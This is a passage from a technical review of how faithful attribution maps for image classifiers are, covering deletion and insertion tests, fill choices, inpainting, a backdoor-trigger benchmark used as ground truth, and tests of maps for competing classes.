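DiffCAM has the best scores in every row, though LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, nearly matches it on ImageNet with 0.738 and 0.792. All the methods do badly on the collapsed lungs. For pairs of similar bird species, DiffCAM found the distinguishing body parts slightly better than GALORE, an earlier method for contrasting two classes, with a precision of 0.61 against 0.60 and a recall of 0.17 against 0.16.

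Like the earlier overlap tests, these results don't establish what the classifier used. When Li and colleagues randomised the classification layer, the DiffCAM map stayed exactly the same, because the formula never uses that layer. The map did change when they randomised the layers that compute the features. DiffCAM therefore explains how an image's features differ from those of a group, so two classifiers that share those features but make opposite predictions would get identical maps. The same is true of COCOA when it explains a representation.

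### When the groups differ in their background

Neither method can separate the difference a user has in mind from other differences between the examples. *DiffCAM* shows a photograph of a car for which the map highlights a bridge when the only reference is the single nearest image. With more references, the map highlights the car's body instead. The bridge is highlighted because a single reference has no spread, so $S_v$ is zero and the weights are just the feature difference between the two photographs, including their backgrounds.

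More examples don't help if the same background tends to appear with the class. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) learned a direction in ResNet50's features for each of 148 kinds of object, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. The direction for "car" also responded to roads, and the one for "building" often responded to an upper corner of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. They then learned a second set of directions without any images of the object, using images that the first set had wrongly classified as containing it. These still detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the originals.

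In that study, the method closest to COCOA's direction is the difference between the two groups' average features. Its accuracy was 80% on ordinary images but only 54%, near the 50% expected from guessing, after Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds at random. Larger groups did not improve its accuracy. The choice of image collection also matters. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), switching collections gave 69 of 123 neurons in the same network very different labels.

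DiffCAM's correction for the group's spread can also make the map negative where the image doesn't differ from the group. Suppose feature 1 responds to both an animal and the brightness of the background, and feature 2 responds only to the brightness. If the image differs from the group's mean by 1 in feature 1 and by 0 in feature 2, and $S_v$ has rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the weights are $(1, -1)$. Subtracting feature 2 cancels the brightness and isolates the animal, but it also makes the map negative wherever feature 2 is active. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a linear model with these same weights and calls a feature like feature 2 a suppressor variable.

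A plain difference of averages would give $(1, 0)$ instead. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of direction on images with artificial concepts, such as timestamps added to photographs of skin. The difference of averages was closer to the true direction, while a linear classifier's weights separated the groups better. Averaging removes signals that vary independently of the concept, but it keeps signals that usually occur with it, such as a road that appears with nearly every car.

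The most direct remedy is to match the backgrounds of the two groups. If the corpus shows cows on grass and the foil shows camels on sand, a patch of grass raises only the similarity to the corpus and scores as evidence for "cow". With horses on grass as the foil, the grass raises both similarities and largely cancels out, as the fur did in the dog photograph. However, if the network recognises cows partly by the grass, the matched foil will mostly hide that too. Running both foils and comparing the maps would show how much of the score comes from the grass.

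## Tests of whether the scores reflect what the classifier uses

Changing the foil can show how much of a score comes from the grass in a photograph, but not whether the classifier relies on grass. Researchers usually test this by altering the pixels a map ranks highest and recording the classifier's output, which should change quickly if the map is faithful.

### How insertion and deletion work

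The deletion test starts from the photograph and replaces its pixels with a fill, highest-scoring first. After each step, the test records the class's logit or probability. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these values, and lower is better. The insertion test starts from an image that contains only the fill and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

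Suppose an image has four patches and a class probability of 0.9. If deleting them in one order gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.2. If the reverse order gives 0.9, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.1, the average is 0.64, so the first order is much better.

Both tests need a fill, so they have a reference of their own, which may differ from the one used to make the map. A linear classifier shows why this matters. If pixel $i$ has weight $w_i$ and brightness $x_i$, replacing it with $r_i$ lowers the logit by

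$$w_i (x_i - r_i)$$

whatever the other pixels contain. Replacing the pixels with the largest drops first gives the best deletion score. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients (IG) rank the pixels in exactly this order if they use the same reference $r$. A map made with any other reference can at best tie.

Suppose a classifier's logit is the brightness of patch B minus twice the brightness of patch A. For an image where A is black (0) and B is light (0.9), the logit is 0.9.

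| Score | Patch A | Patch B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion against black | 0 | 0.9 | B |
| Occlusion against white | 2 | −0.1 | A |
| Sum of the two, $S$ | 2 | 0.8 | A |
| Difference from black to white, $D$ | −2 | 1 | B |

With a black fill, deleting B first lowers the logit to 0, while deleting A first leaves it at 0.9. With a white fill, deleting A first lowers the logit to −1.1, while deleting B first raises it to 1. Each fill therefore favours the map made with the same colour.

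For a linear classifier, ranking patches by $S$ gives the best result on the average of the black and white deletion curves, so that average would be a fair test of the summed maps in XRAI. Deletion doesn't suit $D$ under any fill, because every curve starts from the photograph and $D$ does not depend on what the photograph shows in the patch. A better test for $D$ would fill the top-ranked patches with black in one copy of the photograph and white in another, then compare the classifier's outputs.

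### Changing the fill changes the winner

Picard and colleagues prove two cases of this dependence for linear classifiers. With a zero fill, IG, occlusion and two related methods have the best deletion score. When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, they conclude that ranking pixels by the plain gradient is best. That ranking should be reversed, because the noise brightens each pixel by 0.5 on average and the logit therefore falls fastest when the pixels with the most negative weights come first. Their main conclusion still holds, because the best order with noise depends only on the weights and not on the image.

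For real networks, they computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50. They used eleven fills:

- zero, a random colour, and the dataset's mean and median colours
- the image's own mean colour
- two kinds of random noise
- the image's pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- two versions of the image with scrambled spatial frequencies

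The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, and it did so again when nine fills were tested on a vision transformer. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look better by choosing a fill that suits it.

Insertion rankings were much more stable on ResNet50, but this doesn't make insertion more reliable. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. Insertion starts with only fill, so the highest-scoring maps are those that most quickly restore something the network can recognise. On the transformer, insertion rankings also varied with the fill, though less than deletion rankings.

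Picard and colleagues found that when 12 methods were ranked by insertion score minus deletion score, the rankings still changed across ten fills. Earlier work had proposed this difference as a more stable measure. Picard and colleagues suggest that the earlier work found stability because it had not tried fills that remove much information. This difference is part of the evidence for CAAP's lead over other methods, so that lead might change with another fill.

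These results apply to two-reference scores, since the choice of fill affects any map tested this way. MIL-AIC and MIL-SIC start from tissue of the opposite class instead of a blank image, which makes the images more realistic but still ties the result to one reference.

### Missing evidence or a damaged image

Occlusion scores don't distinguish between two possible reasons a classifier's probability falls after a patch turns black. The patch may have contained evidence for the class, or the black square may have made the image so unlike the training data that the classifier fails regardless of what the patch contained.

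Among the eleven fills, those that removed more information, measured by how far the logits shrank, also moved the image further from the training data. Picard and colleagues propose a fill made for each network to improve this trade-off. They fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset, then adjust how the frequencies line up until the network's last internal layer is as close to zero as possible. This fill removes more information than the usual ones while staying closer to the training data.

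This remedy has limits. The search may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the whole fill brings the last layer to zero, a piece of it inside a photograph may not be neutral. The last layer's constant terms can still favour some classes. A better trade-off also doesn't prove that the new fill ranks attribution methods more correctly. Proving that would take a test with a known answer.

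Extreme fill values can make deletion scores less informative, as a medical example shows. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They replaced patches with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity, and their black and white values lay outside the range of the test scans. They also tried attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the selected patches and so needs no fill. The table gives the deletion scores of four of the maps, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention across layers and weights it by gradients, and Grad-SAM and HiResCAM are other gradient-based methods.

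| Map | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches are blacked out, the best map beats a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking instead, HiResCAM beats random by almost 0.1. The scores with black patches are all close to one third, the score expected from guessing among three classes, so the first few black patches probably ruin the prediction wherever they are.

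Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but their results support this less clearly than the paper suggests, because the order of these four maps barely changes. Only the top two trade places, by at most 0.01, which is within the margin of error. The distance between good maps and random ones does change. The position of another method, GMAR, is uncertain because the paper gives its score under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

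The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans. A map can still be faithful to a poor classifier, so this doesn't invalidate the study, but the results may differ for a better one. The lesson about black and white fills also applies to two-reference scores. If both fills ruin the prediction, $D$ will be near zero even for a patch that matters.

Sara Hooker and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar images another way, by retraining the classifier on images with missing pixels. This makes the altered images familiar, but Yang and colleagues object that the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain.

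### Realistic fills can restore the evidence

Inpainting models take the idea behind Prediction Difference Analysis further by generating content that fits the rest of the image, which avoids unnatural squares. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) added inpainting to the region-scoring method LIME in *Inpainting Insights*. Their version, LILI, fills the masked image segments using the inpainting model LaMa. They compared it with standard LIME, which uses each segment's mean colour, and with LIME-G, which uses an older inpainting model.

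The motivating example is a photograph of a sticking plaster. None of the eight fixed fills tested, including black and several kinds of average colour, ranked the plaster as the most important segment, but LILI did. A fixed fill can fail because it resembles what it replaces, or because the outline of the filled segment still reveals the object.

| Measure | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
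| Distance from real images (FID, lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Explanation quality, best setting (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.744 | −1.816 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (higher is better) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per image | 4.4 | 8.7 to 9.2 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

The first row gives the distance between 50,000 altered images and the 10,000 photographs they came from, measured using the internal features of an InceptionV3 network. LILI's distance is by far the lowest, but an inpainter that redrew the original photograph would achieve an even lower one. A low distance therefore shows that the altered images have features similar to those of natural photographs, but it does not show that the evidence is gone.

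The quality measure crops the image to the smallest rectangle containing the highest-scoring segments, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it, so it needs no fills. The score is lower, and better, when the crop is small and the classifier gives the class a high probability. LILI's lead over LIME is 0.19 on 100 images, but the middle half of LILI's scores spans more than 1 and the paper reports no significance test, so the improvement is plausible but uncertain.

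A photograph of rose hips shows how inpainting can fail. The mask covered three of them but left traces at the edges, and LaMa used these traces to redraw the rose hips. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so the rose hips appeared not to matter. When Lindl and colleagues widened the mask by 8 pixels, LaMa drew background instead and the confidence fell sharply. But LILI scored worst on the quality measure at 8 pixels (−1.692) and best at 3 pixels. A wider mask also covers parts of neighbouring segments, which makes their scores harder to separate.

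Widening the mask can't help when the evidence is in the surroundings. Picard and colleagues discuss a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. As with the blue sky in Prediction Difference Analysis, an inpainter replaces masked snow with more snow. If the mask covers the dog, the inpainter may fill it with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". In another example, one map marked random pixels and the other a structured region, but the inpainted images had the same content and would get the same deletion score.

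These findings apply directly to any two-reference score that uses inpainting for one of its references. Using a flat colour for the other would at least expose the conflict. If a patch scores high against grey and near zero against inpainted content, either the grey damaged the image or the inpainter restored the evidence. Looking at the inpainted image will often show which happened, as it did for the rose hips.

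### A trigger planted in advance

The tests above have no correct map to compare against. Yang and colleagues create one by training a network with a backdoor, so that it predicts a chosen class when a photograph contains a particular pattern, the trigger. They have a clean copy of each photograph without the trigger, and use it to restore the pixels that a map ranks highest for the chosen class. If those pixels cover the trigger, the network should return to the original class.

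In the notation used here, with $\tilde x$ for the image with the trigger, $x$ for the clean copy, $m$ for the restored region and $c$ for the trigger's class, the change is

$$p_c(\tilde x_{m \leftarrow x}) - p_c(\tilde x)$$

This is $D$ for the region $m$, with the triggered and the clean content as the two references. Both are close to the network's training images, so damage to the image is much less of a concern. The benchmark also measures the share of the trigger that a map highlights.

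The 2024 experiments tested nine methods on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. Gradient methods did best on the small photographs, while IG-type methods did best on the traffic signs and gave more consistent results across datasets. Every method was better at lowering the probability of the trigger's class than at restoring the original class.

A procedure that keeps only references that pass its validity check improved four IG-type methods on all three datasets. This result supports the view that the choice of reference matters, and it applies directly to IG-based scores with two or more references. The benchmark left out occlusion and LIME, partly because they require a lot of computation, so its results extend to occlusion-based scores only by analogy.

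Yang and colleagues also tested weighted contrast, which compares a class with the other likely classes. It did about as well as the usual output for IG-type methods, but worse for Grad-CAM and plain gradients. Grad-CAM-type methods generally did better when explaining probabilities, and IG-type methods did better with logits, though the gap shrank as the number of classes grew. These results concern contrast between classes, so they are relevant to two-reference scores only when choosing which output to explain.

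The benchmark would be misleading for methods such as GANMEX, which look for a close match from another class. The clean copy is a perfect match, and comparing the two images pixel by pixel locates the trigger without running the classifier. A high score would therefore not show that the method tracks the classifier. A planted trigger is also simpler than most natural evidence, because a single pattern decides the class. A method that finds the trigger may still miss evidence split across several parts, such as a bird's beak and crown.

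### Maps for competing classes

If a map explains why a classifier labels a photograph "tiger shark", the map for "great white shark" should look different, at least where the two species differ. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this in *CASE*. For each image, they made one map for the most probable class and one for the second most probable, then measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. A method passes if a statistical test shows that the median overlap is below 50%. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each network and kept those it classified correctly.

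| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

CASE is their own method. It finds the classes that the network most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients. It then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average:

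$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\gamma \cdot \bar\gamma}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\, \bar\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the target's gradient and $\bar\gamma$ is the average gradient for the confused classes. CASE passes a test for shared evidence, as expected, because the formula removes that evidence.

On DenseNet, every method passed when the maps came from the last convolutional layer, but only CASE and Score-CAM passed when they came from a later normalisation layer. On average, fewer than 20 channels per class were active in the convolutional layer, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. Williamson and colleagues suggest that the few active channels differ more between classes. A failure may therefore be due to the choice of layer as much as to the method.

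Passing the class test doesn't show that a map is faithful, since two random maps would share only about 5% of their top pixels and pass easily. A faithful map can also fail, because similar classes share evidence and the two most probable classes are often similar. But deletion alone would miss the failures that the class test detects. When Williamson and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels on ResNet, average confidence fell by 0.134 to 0.141 for all six methods, although four of them had failed the class test.

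The breast MRI study examined the same issue by averaging each method's maps over all three classes, which removed their class specificity. Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random map's 0.512. Most of its advantage over the random map therefore came from being specific to one class. For this reason alone, a class-specific method can look better than one that ignores the class.

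Both studies vary the class, not the reference, so they apply to two-reference scores by analogy. The overlap test is easy to run on such scores, but the result depends on whether the signs are kept. With two classes, the values of $D$ for their probabilities are exact negatives, so the top patches ranked by signed value differ completely, while maps of absolute values are identical. The test can't be run on Contrastive Integrated Gradients in its usual form, because the method combines the logits of all classes and gives only one map for a fixed reference.

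### "Why this class?" and "Why not that one?"

Whether a map should include shared evidence depends on the question being asked. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts explanations along two axes. The first, called the reference frame, separates "why a husky?" from "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?". The reference here is another class, not another input. The second axis separates a single class such as "husky" from a group such as "dog". In the paper's example, fur texture may help to tell a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the image shows a dog and not a cat.

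They propose four deletion tests for different combinations and apply them to ten methods, five for convolutional networks and five for transformers. One of the ten, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), appears in both groups. It extends IG to several layers of the network. They adapted the methods to each question, for example by explaining the difference between two class scores. The next table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where higher is better:

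| Method | Sports car, not convertible | Sports car, not other cars | Car | Car, not truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| IG | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

The column headings are examples of each kind of question. IIA also came first on every other network and dataset. Elisha and two co-authors had earlier helped develop IIA. When it came only third on an older test of class contrast, they took this as a sign that the test was flawed. That inference needs independent evidence that IIA is better.

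Elisha and colleagues conclude from the higher numbers in the last two columns that groups are easier to explain than single classes. But the tests use different formulas, so their values aren't comparable. The group scores are also hard to reconcile with the formulas as printed. Each group has at least five classes, whose probabilities sum to at most 1, so the average drop per class can't exceed 0.2. If the table is in percentages, neither group column can exceed 20.

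The methods rank in the same order in all four columns, so these results give little reason to choose different methods for different questions. The distinction between the questions is still useful, and by analogy it also applies to two-reference scores. A black and a white reference can help answer "why a killer whale?", while an image of a shark suits "why a killer whale and not a shark?". A test built for one question can give a low score to a correct answer to the other. The tests remove pixels by painting them black, although Elisha and colleagues report similar trends with blur, noise and other fills.

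### Similar predictions, different maps

Even a faithful map describes only one network. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested how closely maps agree between networks trained for the same task. They trained six pretrained networks to predict how authentic AI-generated images look to people. They kept the pretrained part of each network fixed and trained only a small part at the end, ten times per network.

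The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.50 to 0.63, out of an estimated maximum of about 0.82. Grad-CAM maps from repeated training of the same network had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. This stability partly comes from the design, since most of each network never changed. Grad-CAM maps from different networks agreed only weakly to moderately. Maps from occlusion with black squares had average correlations close to zero between networks, except for 0.35 between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19.

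This disagreement doesn't prove that the maps are wrong, because the networks may rely on different evidence. The VGG networks seem to rely on different evidence from the others, and their maps also differed from the rest. Once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for how good the images looked, the correlation between predicted and rated authenticity was at most 0.03 for the VGG networks, but 0.15 to 0.24 for the others. Noise also lowers the correlations between occlusion maps, which assign a value to every pixel and so are noisier than smooth Grad-CAM maps.

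The study's models predict ratings rather than classes, so its findings apply to two-reference scores by analogy, although those scores combine the same kind of occlusion map. If two equally accurate tumour classifiers produce different maps, neither map can be read as a description of the tumour itself. Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained versions raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, but computing an occlusion map for the combined model took several hours per image.

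### Maps and test examples

Stephen Casper, a researcher in AI safety and interpretability, objects on more practical grounds that researchers have learned little from attribution maps that they would not have learned from test examples. For example, a map that highlights snow suggests that the husky classifier relies on it, but photographs of huskies on grass and of wolves in snow would test this directly. These photographs would also show how often the classifier goes wrong, which a map cannot show.

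The objection has less force against scores computed by replacing part of an image, because each altered image is itself a test example. If painting a killer whale's back white lowers the classifier's killer whale probability from 0.80 to 0.30, that drop is a fact about the classifier, regardless of the map a method produces. A map can still save work by showing where to try such changes, since nobody could prepare all the examples by hand for a slide with thousands of patches. But computing a map from gradients alone doesn't test any of these changes, so a researcher still needs to make the replacement and run the classifier.
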